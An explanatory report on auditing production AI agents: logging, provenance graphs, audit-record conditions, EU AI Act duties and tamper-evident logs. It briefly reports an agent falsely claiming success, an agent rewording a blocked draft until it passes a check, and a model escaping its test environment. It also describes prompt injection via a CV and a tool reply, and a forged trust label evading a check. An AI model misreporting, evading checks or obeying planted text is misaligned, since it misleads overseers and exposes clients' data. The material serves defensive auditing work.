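# Proving data flows, agent actions and safe failure in production AI systems

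## What has to be proved about an AI agent in production

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task by calling other software. The model itself only produces text, but the software around it carries out the actions it requests, such as deleting files, sending messages, making payments and querying databases. An agent is in production once it does this with real data for real users. From then on, people who did not build it may need evidence about it. They might include a customer whose details went to the wrong person, an auditor, a regulator or a court.

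Companies can usually show what they permitted an agent to do, but it is harder to show what the agent did. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine points out that a policy of minimal access does not prove that the agent had minimal access at the time of an incident.

### One run, step by step

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical but ordinary case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the recipient is a client who had asked when an order would arrive, and the outside service is the carrier's parcel tracking.

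The run starts when the employee types a request. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, then assembles the context, which is everything the model reads at one step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the usual contents as standing instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and message history. The context may also include notes from earlier runs, called the agent's memory.

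The model reads the context and writes text, which may be a reply to the employee or a tool call. A tool call is a request for the harness to run a particular function with particular inputs, here a lookup in the customer database. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting models to tools, gives each tool a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it expects. It describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the context and the user's request. The harness, not the model, runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the harness stops the loop.

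| Step | New in the context | What the model writes | What happens outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, the employee's request | Tool call: look up the client's records | The database returns the records |
| 2 | The records | Tool call: query the tracking service | The order number leaves the company |
| 3 | The service's reply | The email, in a tool call to send it | The message reaches the client |
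| 4 | The mail server's confirmation | "I have replied to the client" | Nothing |

A side effect is a change that a tool call makes outside the agent, such as a deleted file or a sent message. The email is the obvious side effect here, and the company cannot take it back. The query in step 2 also sent data out of the company, although its purpose was only to fetch data.

Writers on agents do not yet agree on where a harness begins and ends. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors separate a "scaffold", assembled before the run, from the harness that executes it, but drops the distinction because the harness keeps rebuilding the scaffold's contents during the run. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management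 of the context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys its instructions. De Macedo's motivating case, an agent that hits an obstacle and reports a success that never happened, shows why that control is needed. In the email run, the mail server's confirmation counts as evidence because it came from outside the model, whereas the closing line "I have replied to the client" is only more generated text.

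The harness is the natural place to keep records because the model's inputs and tool calls pass through it. Saving the conversation is not always enough, however, because some harnesses compact the context when a long run approaches the limit of what the model can read at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the history and continue from the summary, which omits redundant tool results. After that, the model may be reading a paraphrase of a document instead of the document itself. Anyone who wants to know what was in the model's context at step 40 needs a copy of the context from that step.

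### Four questions the next morning

Nian and colleagues draw three questions from the complaint: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Compliance and responsibility both depend on facts about data, actions, causes and failure, which call for different evidence. It helps to ask about them separately:

- Where did the data go?
- What did the agent do?
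- Why did it do that?
- What should it have done if a document had been missing or planted?

Suppose the email mentioned a discount that belongs to another client. The figure may have come from the customer records, from the tracking service's reply, or from a note the agent saved weeks ago. It may also have gone to places about which nobody has complained yet. To find out, an investigator needs provenance: the recorded origin of a piece of data or an action, and the steps that led to it. Searching for copied text will not do, because a model rewrites what it reads, and "15 per cent" in a contract can become "the reduction we agreed" in an email. (Information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and refuses operations that would break a rule about those labels, aims to settle the matter before anything leaves.)

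Proving what the agent did means accounting for the whole sequence of tool calls, with their inputs and results, including calls that failed or that a policy check refused. It also means showing that the agent was the one acting. If the agent worked through the employee's own account, the mail server's log will show the employee as the sender. According to the piece in Infosecurity Magazine, shared accounts and borrowed user credentials are one reason attribution becomes difficult.

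Asking why an agent acted can mean asking what caused the action or what supported it, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. A false note in memory, for instance, can cause an action without supporting it. An investigator may therefore need to establish both what caused the agent to mention the discount and whether it had good grounds to do so. Neither question can be settled by the agent's own explanation or by its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The same model produces both, and only experiments can show how closely they match what caused the action.

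The question about planted documents arises from prompt injection, in which someone places text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no direct access to the system and only writes something it will later process. In the email run, the tracking service's reply could contain an instruction to send the client's full price history, and the model might follow it.

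David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure the database never treats the submitted text as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it predicts each token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, without separating data from instructions. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully remove the risk, and advises them to limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

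### Failing safely

An agent fails safely if it ends in a state whose harm is bounded and reports that the task is incomplete. If the tracking service returns an error, for example, the agent might leave a draft in the employee's folder with a note that the delivery date is missing. This would be abstention, which means declining to answer or act because there is too little information. An agent that guesses a date and sends the email has also failed, but nobody will notice until the parcel fails to arrive.

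Suppose the company scans outgoing mail for personal data and the scanner crashes. A system that fails closed refuses to send the email, while one that fails open sends it unscanned. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes failing open to a wish to "fail functional", which means to keep the system running and save on administration and support.

Failing closed reduces availability. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, blocks ordinary actions when a signature is invalid, a field is missing or information about the robot's state is stale, so a clock or network failure can stop work. The design allows a few pre-authorised exceptions for emergencies, such as stopping all motion or requesting human help.

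Refusing to act can also cause harm. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two aims that are often both called "safe". A system that *fails safe* prevents damage but may allow a security compromise, while one that *fails secure* keeps its secure state but may cause damage. For example, an agent that halts halfway through moving a customer's account may expose no data but still leave the customer without an account.

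Degraded mode is an option between stopping and normal operation, in which the agent keeps running with fewer permissions or functions, such as read-only access. It resembles NIST's *fail soft*, the selective shutdown of non-essential functions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for agent systems, has the runtime record the degraded mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. Without that record, an investigator might blame the model for ignoring a document that the harness had stopped fetching.

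### Why ordinary logs fall short

In the example, the company's database logged a query from an authorised account, its mail server logged a delivered message, and neither logged an error.

Such logs are very useful for ordinary software, because a programmer who has the program and its input can often run it again and reproduce the fault. Timing and network conditions also affect traditional software, so *AI Trust OS* (2026) overstates its contrast with agents when it claims that inputs and deterministic logic fully characterise such software's behaviour, but the contrast is real. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software that runs it commonly picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. One different word early in a run can lead to a different tool call later, so the same request over the same records may produce a harmless email on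 Monday and a leak on Tuesday. Running the agent again can show what it is capable of doing, but establishing what it did in an earlier run requires a record made at the time.

Text in an agent's context can also give the agent a new task. In an ordinary billing program, a customer record can change the amount charged, but it cannot give the program a new task unless the program has a flaw. Explaining an agent's behaviour therefore requires the documents it read, much as it requires source code, and a log that keeps a document's name but not its content at the time is incomplete. David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, tool use and calls to other services. He singles out failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an attack right. Logging this much creates a second copy of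 whatever personal data the agent handled, which someone must then protect or delete.

Even a complete log may not show whether the agent broke a rule. Software can check directly whether a payment exceeded $10,000, but whether an email "discloses another client's terms" depends on its meaning. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith note in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) that traditional formal monitoring assumes observable statements with fixed meanings, while a language model's outputs need interpretation first.

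### From watching to answering for

Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, usually to intervene. Auditing means reconstructing the system's past behavior from evidence.

Observability means that the people who run a system can see its internal steps. For an agent, this typically involves logging every model call, tool call, memory read or write and decision branch, and linking each action to what led to it, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). A trace is the raw step-by-step record of one run. Commercial observability products collect traces mainly to help developers find faults and track performance, and according to *AI Trust OS*, they capture the model's actual inputs and outputs only in some configurations. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that a trace also tends to stop at the edge of one application. In the email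 case, three different organisations may hold the agent's trace, the database log and the carrier's log.

Auditability requires more of a system, which must leave enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge compliance and assign responsibility. Nian and colleagues divide it into five conditions, including that the record be protected against undetected changes. The audit record is the part of the recorded evidence that the operator keeps and protects so that someone else can check it later. The goal is accountability, which exists when an auditor can reach a verdict on whether the system complied and who or what was responsible for any violation.

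An AI agent can be observable without being auditable. A good dashboard may show an engineer that the agent read two clients' records before it wrote an email, but if the engineer can edit or delete the trace, the client's lawyer has little reason to rely on it. Blocking bad actions as they occur doesn't remove the need for a record, because the same questions arise when the filter wrongly allows an email. The Model Context Protocol recommends that software that calls tools log their use for audit ("should"), but it requires servers to validate inputs and control access ("must").

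### What "prove" can mean

People who claim to have proved something about an agent may mean very different things by it.

A mathematical guarantee covers every run that meets its assumptions, including runs that nobody has tried. If the data is suitably labelled and a harness enforces the labels, a designer might prove that no other client's prices can reach the email tool. But if someone labels the price list "public" by mistake, the prices can still get out, even though the theorem is true. In monitoring, Alamdari and colleagues prove under stated conditions that their method for checking rules over time is sound, but the method depends on a separate component to recognise events such as "payment confirmed" in the text. That component may itself be a language model, and it can be wrong.

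Cryptographic checks apply to particular pieces of data. A digital signature lets anyone with the matching public key verify that the holder of a secret key signed exactly these bytes. An attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which software it is running. The company can use a signature to show that Tuesday's record has not changed since the harness signed it, but not that the harness recorded everything or that the entries were true when it wrote them.

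Testers measure a rate by running an agent many times under known conditions and counting the outcomes. If they plant an instruction in 1,000 tracking replies and the agent obeys 20 of them, the rate is 2 per cent for those instructions, that model and that harness. An attacker can write different instructions, for which the rate may differ. Even a carefully measured rate cannot establish what caused the one email in the complaint.

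For that, the investigator needs a reconstruction after the event, which is an account of one run assembled from the surviving evidence. Even a detailed reconstruction can have gaps because, as Nian and colleagues stress, later analysis cannot add fields that nobody captured. If the harness never saved the tracking service's reply, signing the rest of the record will not recover it, and the company may be unable to tell a planted instruction from the model's own mistake.

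## Theory and law on what an audit record must contain

An investigator who examines the company's records after the complaint must reach a finding that the client or a court could test. Nian and colleagues start from that finding and work back to the record. They represent a complete audit verdict as five slots, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and give each slot a condition that the system must meet before anyone can fill it.

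| Slot | In the email case | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action | The agent sent this text to this client | Action recoverability |
| c, its context in the run | It came after a refused attempt and an approval | Lifecycle coverage |
| ν, the verdict under a stated rule | Complied or violated | Policy checkability |
| r, the responsible party or chain | Email tool, agent, employee | Responsibility attribution |
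| σ, the protection of the record | Signed entries, for example | Evidence integrity |

Nian and colleagues argue that all five conditions are necessary because any of them can fail while the others hold. For example, a log may cover every action but have no field for approvals, or it may support every check but sit in a database that an administrator can edit. They considered adding a sixth condition, but they count timeliness as part of policy checkability, where it is the delay before someone can determine a violation, and they treat privacy as a limit on how a company may collect evidence rather than part of what makes a system auditable. They do not formally prove that the list is complete, and they have not yet audited a deployed system against all five conditions.

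### The email run in numbers

Suppose the run was longer than the four steps described earlier. The agent looked up the client's records, read a note from its memory, queried the tracking service, got a timeout and queried it again. It tried to send a first draft, but a policy check blocked it. It then opened the price list, asked the employee to approve a new draft, received the approval, sent the email and saved a note. These are ten actions relevant to the company's rules.

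The company's log contains nine of the ten actions. It lacks the memory read because the harness loads notes into the context without a tool call. The *action coverage rate* is therefore 9/10.

To reconstruct an action, an investigator needs five fields: the tool's name, the time, the account, the inputs and the result. The log keeps only the first three, so its *record fidelity*, the average share of needed fields kept for each recorded action, is 3/5. This rate has to be read together with the share of actions recorded, because the log covers only 9 of the run's 10 actions. It therefore holds 27 of the 50 fields that a full record would contain.

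The company set four rules for the agent. All four are what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, which software can check against the fields of a record.

| Rule | Missing field it needs | Verdict from the log |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses only tools on its approved list | None | Complied |
| An email goes only to the client whose records the agent looked up | Inputs | Undecidable |
| The employee approves the exact text that goes out | Inputs | Undecidable |
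| No email goes out once a lookup has returned another client's data | Results | Undecidable |

One of the four rules is decidable. The third is the most frustrating for the investigator, because the log records both the approval and the email a minute later. Without the inputs, nobody can tell whether the employee approved the text of that email or the previous draft.

Nian and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule needs, and let S be the steps whose records could help to decide it. If some field in F is absent from the record of every step in S, the rule is undecidable from those records. This follows because an auditor can decide the rule only if each field in F appears in at least one of them.

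The number of log entries is not part of the proposition. If the company responded to the complaint by logging every model call and every retry, it might collect 10,000 entries per run and raise its coverage to 10/10, but with the same three fields, still only one of the four rules would be decidable. Adding inputs to the existing nine entries would make three rules decidable, and adding results as well would make the fourth decidable.

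A log that has a field for inputs may still not be enough to settle a case, for instance if the harness filled in the field for the refused email but left it blank for the one that went out. A coverage rate of 9/10 can also mislead because it counts all actions equally, and the missing memory read may be where the other client's discount came from. Nian and colleagues define an auditable run as one that meets a threshold on each of seven such measures, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

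*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed recorded agent runs through software that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs, because without those fields it could do little more than flag risky types of action.

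Rules that depend on what a text means, like the one behind the client's complaint, are not structural, and Nian and colleagues list checking such rules as an open problem.

### Gaps that look as if nothing happened

Even a full entry for the email would not show the investigator which steps led to it. If the log omits the refused first draft, the email appears to have passed the policy check on the first attempt, even though the agent may have reworded it until it passed. Lifecycle coverage concerns phases such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers to other agents.

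Nian and colleagues measure how complete a record is by the share of phases it shows and the amount of activity in the phases it misses. A log that shows nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand in the tenth.

If the log shows no approval, either nobody approved the email or somebody did and the harness failed to record it. The log is the same in both cases, and the coverage figure cannot distinguish them because calculating it requires already knowing how many phases occurred.

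Explicit markers would help. For example, the harness could record that the approval phase opened at 10:04:10 and closed at 10:04:11 with no approver, so the log would show that no approval was given. An opening marker without a closing one suggests that the run or the logging was interrupted. This works only if the harness writes a marker for every phase it might have entered, including the ones it skipped. A hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it, can reveal if someone later deletes a marker, but it can't show that the harness failed to write one. Nian and colleagues leave the matter as an open measurement problem.

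Wang and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask how to score a trace for completeness, because what is missing from a trace cannot be counted from the trace itself. They suggest running test tasks under a reference harness that records everything and comparing the ordinary harness's trace with that one. This test can show what a harness tends to miss, but not what it missed on the day of the complaint.

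### What influenced the email and what supported it

Several documents were in the context when the model wrote the discount into the email. Wang and colleagues represent a run as a graph to separate what produced the discount figure from what justified it. Some nodes are artifacts with content, such as a document, a tool result, a memory note or a claim in the email. Others are occurrences with an actor and a time span, such as a tool call or a memory write. Each link between nodes has one of nine labels, grouped into four families by how someone can establish the link.

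Say the client is called Keller, and the memory note reads "Brandt gets 15 per cent off".

| Family | Labels | How to establish the link | The note and the email to Keller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | Read it from the harness's log | The harness put the note in the context |
| Causal | Trigger, Depend-on | Remove or change the source and run the step again | Without the note, the email mentions no discount |
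| Derivation | Derive | Compare the two texts | "Your 15 per cent" restates the note's figure |
| Support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Judge whether one text warrants the other or conflicts with it | A note about Brandt does not warrant a claim about Keller |

The note therefore influenced the email and supplied its content but did not support it. A graph with only one kind of link, or a log that listed the note as a "source", would hide this.

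The test for support in this scheme takes a note's content as given, so a false note can still support a claim. If the note had wrongly read "Keller gets 15 per cent off", it would support the sentence in the email. When the investigator finds the contract, which grants no discount, she adds a Contradict link from the contract to the note and an Invalidate link from the contract to the claim. The older links stay, so the graph shows both that the email relied on the note and that the note was later found to be false.

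Of the two causal labels, Trigger means that one step caused another to happen, as when the timeout led to a second query, and Depend-on means that one step affected how another turned out. Wang and colleagues deliberately have no label for "came after", since neighbouring entries in a log may be unrelated.

Every link also records its origin. Use and Generate links come directly from the harness. Depend-on links are always inferred, as are most judgements about support. The weakest links are *declared* ones, which rest on the agent's own account, such as a footnote citing the contract.

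This complicates the responsibility slot in the verdict. Nian and colleagues treat responsibility as a chain that runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it, and a harness can log this chain. But a log can't show whether the note *caused* the leak, because that depends on what would have happened without it. To find out, the investigator would have to rerun the step from the saved context without the note, and do so many times because the model's output varies. Even then, Wang and colleagues expect several defensible graphs of one run, since annotators disagree about, for example, whether a document that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency.

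A record that keeps only the links between claims and their sources is easier to read, so a company might prefer it, but it loses information. Wang and colleagues define this reduced view mathematically and show that two runs that used different tools in a different order can produce the same view. In their worked example, the reduced view keeps seven of the full graph's twenty links and adds four new ones. The new links mark text that may have reached the answer, though nobody has judged whether the text supports it. One of the dropped links shows that a tool call's inputs depended on a particular value, which someone investigating a leak would look for.

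### Where the harness has to write

Which parts of such a graph are logged depends on when the harness makes an entry. Shah and Kathrotia, both at Google, propose making one whenever the harness moves information between stores. They distinguish four stores: the working context, the session history, the agent's long-term memory, and the outside environment of files, databases and websites. They identify eight kinds of transfer, which move information between these stores or pass work to another agent.

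| Transfer | What the harness records | What it would settle in the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Source, trust and secrecy labels, hash of the content | That the tracking reply came from outside |
| Context assembly | Hashes of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled notes | Which memory notes the model read |
| Compaction | Constraints and identifiers kept or lost, pointer to the full transcript | Whether "never mention prices" survived the summary |
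| Memory write | Source, writer, labels, result of any check | Where the discount note came from |
| Consolidation of memory | Notes merged, notes replaced, authority of each | Whether a merge dropped the name Brandt |
| Action | Tool, inputs and their sources, approval, time | What went out and who approved it |
| Rollback | Identifiers of the restored states, effects already committed | Whether an email had left before the agent started again |
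| Delegation | Task, data and permissions passed on | Nothing here, as the agent worked alone |

The second row covers the memory read that was missing from the company's log. A log of tool calls never includes such reads, compaction or consolidation, because the harness performs them itself, without a tool call.

Shah and Kathrotia group the failures at these points into three kinds. A transfer can let in unchecked content, rewrite content and lose part of it, or restore an earlier state incompletely. Incomplete restoration can involve the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model's server keeps so that it doesn't have to process the same text twice. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, cached results left over from an abandoned branch of a run changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. An investigator can normally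 see what the model read from a copy of the context, but in those cases the copy would have been misleading. The rollback entry should therefore also identify the cache, or note that a commercial provider hides it.

The harness code must write the entry, since the model may misreport what it read. The harness must also set the source label from its own record of which call returned the content. In the replay study mentioned above, an attacker who planted a single line claiming a trustworthy origin evaded a simple check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the call that requested it stopped the evasion.

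Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 scripted runs. Half were clean, and half contained one of six kinds of fault, such as a forged source, a lost constraint or an approval the agent reused after a rollback. They compared their records with a trace in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software monitoring, and with a plain log of tool calls.

| Record | Faults detected | False alarms on clean runs | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
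|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Log of tool calls | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The last figure in the bottom row fell to 48.3 per cent without the fields that link content to its sources, to 65.0 per cent without the fields for approvals and caches, and to 83.3 per cent without the comparison of text before and after a rewrite.

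Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields, so records designed to show a lost constraint did show one, and these numbers should not be read as detection rates for real incidents. The test does confirm the proposition about missing fields, since the other two formats failed largely where they had no field for the relevant fact. A test on live agents, with faults chosen by someone else, would be more informative.

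This kind of recording adds little overhead. Seven of the eight entry types took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, and compaction took 81.6. The average entry was 524 bytes. Software that also scans each tool call before it runs is slower. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, a tool from their own group, which is still short compared with the seconds a model may take to answer. Checks that need a second model add more overhead, and an attacker can target that model too.

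Shah and Kathrotia make the strong assumption that the harness and the store holding its entries can be trusted, and they exclude an operator who can rewrite that store. They also leave open what happens if an attacker steers the agent onto a channel that the harness does not log, or floods the log with events. These limits are acceptable for a company that wants to find its own faults, but not for a client who suspects the operator.

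### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Article 12(1), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires every high-risk AI system to be capable of logging events automatically for as long as it exists. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. High-risk systems also include AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A company's agent for answering clients' questions about deliveries is probably not high-risk, but an agent the same company used to sift job applications probably would be.

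These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the version of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

Article 12(2) defines the content of the logs by their purpose and names no fields. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, it requires logs to cover events relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for the provider's monitoring after sale, and for monitoring the system in operation. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Only Article 12(3), reproduced by the German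 data-protection consultancy DATUREX, contains a minimum list, which is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd.

| Condition | Article 12, all high-risk systems | Extra minimum for remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Relevant events, no list of fields | The database searched and the inputs that led to a match |
| Lifecycle coverage | Logging over the system's lifetime | Start and end of each use |
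| Policy checkability | No requirement that a given rule be decidable | None |
| Responsibility attribution | No requirement to name anyone | The people who verified the result |
| Evidence integrity | No requirement to reveal tampering | None |

For most agents, Article 12 guarantees none of the five conditions. The three-field log from the email example records events automatically, but a regulator could well find that it lacks the level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" that Article 12(2) requires. The biometric rules come closer to the theory because they require start and end times for each use. They don't require times for the phases within a use, however, so a skipped approval could still look like an unrecorded one. They also require inputs only for searches that produced a match, which leaves out the evidence needed to investigate a missed match.

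Articles 19 and 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) require both providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The limit to logs under their control matters when an agent exchanges messages with outside parties. In a case like the email run, the parcel carrier would be neither provider nor deployer, so the Act would not oblige it to keep the reply that may have contained a planted instruction. The company has that reply only if its own harness saved it.

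Article 15 of the same Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It allows but does not require providers to achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. It does not specify whether a system should fail open or fail closed, and it sets no duty to report that a task is incomplete. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's behaviour, which does not cover an operator who edits its own log. The required measures include, where appropriate, defences against inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection fits that description, although the article does not use the term.

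Pre-market testing is another gap. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a system or model is on the market or in service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the think tank cep, applies this to a July 2026 case in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, while Article 55(1)(c)'s duty to report serious incidents covers models already on the market.

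His reading is persuasive, but it omits that Article 2(8), in the 2024 text, does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, a definition that poorly fits a laboratory test that the model broke out of. The omission matters more to ordinary companies, because one that tries out a recruitment agent on real applicants can't assume that calling the trial a "pilot" exempts it.

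A technical standard could supply the fields that Article 12 omits, and the international bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting one on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. No ISO standard on the subject was final as of May 2026, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), a post on a site for software developers. The post is a weak source for the status of a standard, and the Omnibus has since superseded the date in its title. Until a standard is final, a company has the three purposes in Article 12(2) and its own judgement to guide it. It would be sensible for the company to start from the rules it may one day have to prove it followed and list the fields needed for each.

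### When the record is itself a danger

A record that meets all five conditions contains much that an attacker would want. Wang and colleagues list confidential documents, credentials, tool inputs and long-term memories among the things that traces may hold. In the email case, the full record would include Keller's data, the price list with every other client's terms, and the text of each draft. Anyone who stole the record would get this data without breaking into the database. Keeping such a record is also hard to reconcile with the data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), under which an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires.

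Nian and colleagues reply that systems should still keep records, but design them to better protect privacy. They suggest redaction, encryption, hashes in place of content, and recording only what the rules require. They concede that they have not shown which of these methods leave a record good enough for an audit.

A company can use their proposition to work out in advance which rules each redaction would make undecidable, because to a later auditor a redacted field is the same as one that was never recorded. If the company removes the inputs from the email log, the second and third rules become undecidable. Replacing the inputs with hashes avoids much of that loss. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and identical texts have identical hashes, so an auditor can check that the employee approved the exact text that was sent by comparing the two hashes. Client numbers would also be enough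 to check the rules about recipients and other clients' data.

An ordinary hash of a phone number protects little, since an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose keyed hashes, which nobody can test in this way without a secret key. But if the company stored only a hash of the tracking reply and the carrier has deleted its copy, the investigator will never be able to read the planted instruction. Nor can a hash of the email show whether it disclosed another client's terms. Screenshots, which agents that operate websites rely on, can also expose personal details, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest cropping them or blacking out those details before storage.

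Their design therefore keeps identifiers, labels and hashes in the audit record and the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. Custody can also be split between organisations. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national identity system for agents in which two public agencies each hold part of the link between an agent and the person legally answerable for it, so an investigator must compel both to learn the person's name. A company could do something similar with its logs by giving the encrypted text to one party and the key to another. This would protect the client from a curious administrator, but a legitimate audit would also need both parties to cooperate.

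Wang and colleagues point out a further difficulty with selective disclosure. A company that shows an auditor only part of a record may withhold the part the auditor needs to check. They suggest a commitment to the structure of the trace, meaning its nodes, links and order, without the contents. An auditor could then detect that an entry was missing or had moved without reading any entry.

Deleting records after a fixed period limits the damage from a theft, but the six months in Articles 19 and 26 can be too short for agents with memory. The note about Brandt's discount may remain in use for years after the session in which the agent saved it. Shah and Kathrotia hold that the parts of a session that fed a memory must be kept as long as the memory itself. If the company deletes the transcript after six months but keeps the note, the agent can still put the discount into an email, and nobody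 will be able to find out where it came from.

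## Cryptographic evidence that a record or a model's output is authentic

The company wrote and stores the record of the email run, and it may lose money if the record shows a violation, so Keller's lawyer has reason to ask whether anyone has altered it. Shah and Kathrotia's design cannot settle this, because it assumes that nobody rewrites the store. With hashes and signatures, the lawyer can check part of that assumption herself by calculation.

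### Chaining the records

With a good hash function H, nobody knows how to find two texts that share a fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th record, h_i is its hash, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Changing a record changes its own hash and every later one. Suppose the log has three records and, after the complaint, someone at the company changes a name in the second so that the discount looks like Keller's own. The hashes below are made up and shortened to four characters.

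| Record | Entry | Hash when written | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up Keller's records | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| 2 | Read the note "Brandt gets 15 per cent off", edited to "Keller gets 15 per cent off" | c40e | 19b7 |
| 3 | Sent the email to Keller | 5e92 | d836 |

If the editor changes only the text, anyone who recomputes the hashes will find that the second record no longer matches the stored c40e. But the editor can also overwrite the stored hashes with new ones in almost no time, which makes the chain consistent again. The edit is then detectable only if someone outside the company still has the old final hash, 5e92. Deleting records from the end is also detectable only with that outside copy, since the first two records form a valid chain by themselves.

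### Signing them

If the software that writes the log signs each hash with a secret key, someone who edits the log without the key can recompute the hashes but cannot sign them, and so cannot rebuild the chain. Signed entries are the top level of Nian and colleagues' four-level scale of integrity. Entries have to be signed early, because a signature protects the log only from the time of signing. If a company signs its log the morning after a complaint, anyone could have changed it during the night.

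An intruder who takes over a logging machine may also get the key that protects its log. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a computationally light way to protect the entries written before the break-in. The machine uses a one-way function to derive each entry's key from the previous one, then erases the old key. A separate trusted machine keeps the first key and can recompute the rest. The intruder finds only the current key, so he can neither read earlier entries nor change them undetected. He can still write false entries after the break-in.

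This works for a company that fears a hijacked server, because it assumes the logger was trustworthy until the break-in. Keller's lawyer, however, suspects the company itself. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat the logger, which both builds and signs the log, as untrusted from the beginning. They consider it impractical to stop the logger from destroying or altering records in its custody, so they aim to let outsiders detect when it has done so.

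### Proving one record among a million

To check one record in a plain hash chain, an outsider has to go through every record between it and the final hash. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event is present in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data this way, whereas their prototype needs 3 KB.

It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. If four records have hashes a, b, c and d, the logger computes H(a, b) and H(c, d), then hashes those two together to get a single value, the root. To prove that the third record is in the log, the company gives the lawyer the record and two hashes, d and H(a, b). The lawyer computes c from the record, hashes c with d, hashes H(a, b) with the result, and checks that the final value matches the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so about 20 hashes are enough for a million records (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

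The lawyer can do all this without reading any other client's records. She does receive some of their hashes, so short or guessable records need a secret or random value mixed in before hashing.

After adding a record, the logger signs the new root together with the record's position in the log. This signed checkpoint, which Crosby and Wallach call a commitment, fixes the whole log up to that point. But a dishonest logger could sign a checkpoint on Monday, change Monday's records, and sign a checkpoint for the altered log on Tuesday. An auditor who holds both checkpoints can demand a proof that the second log extends the first.

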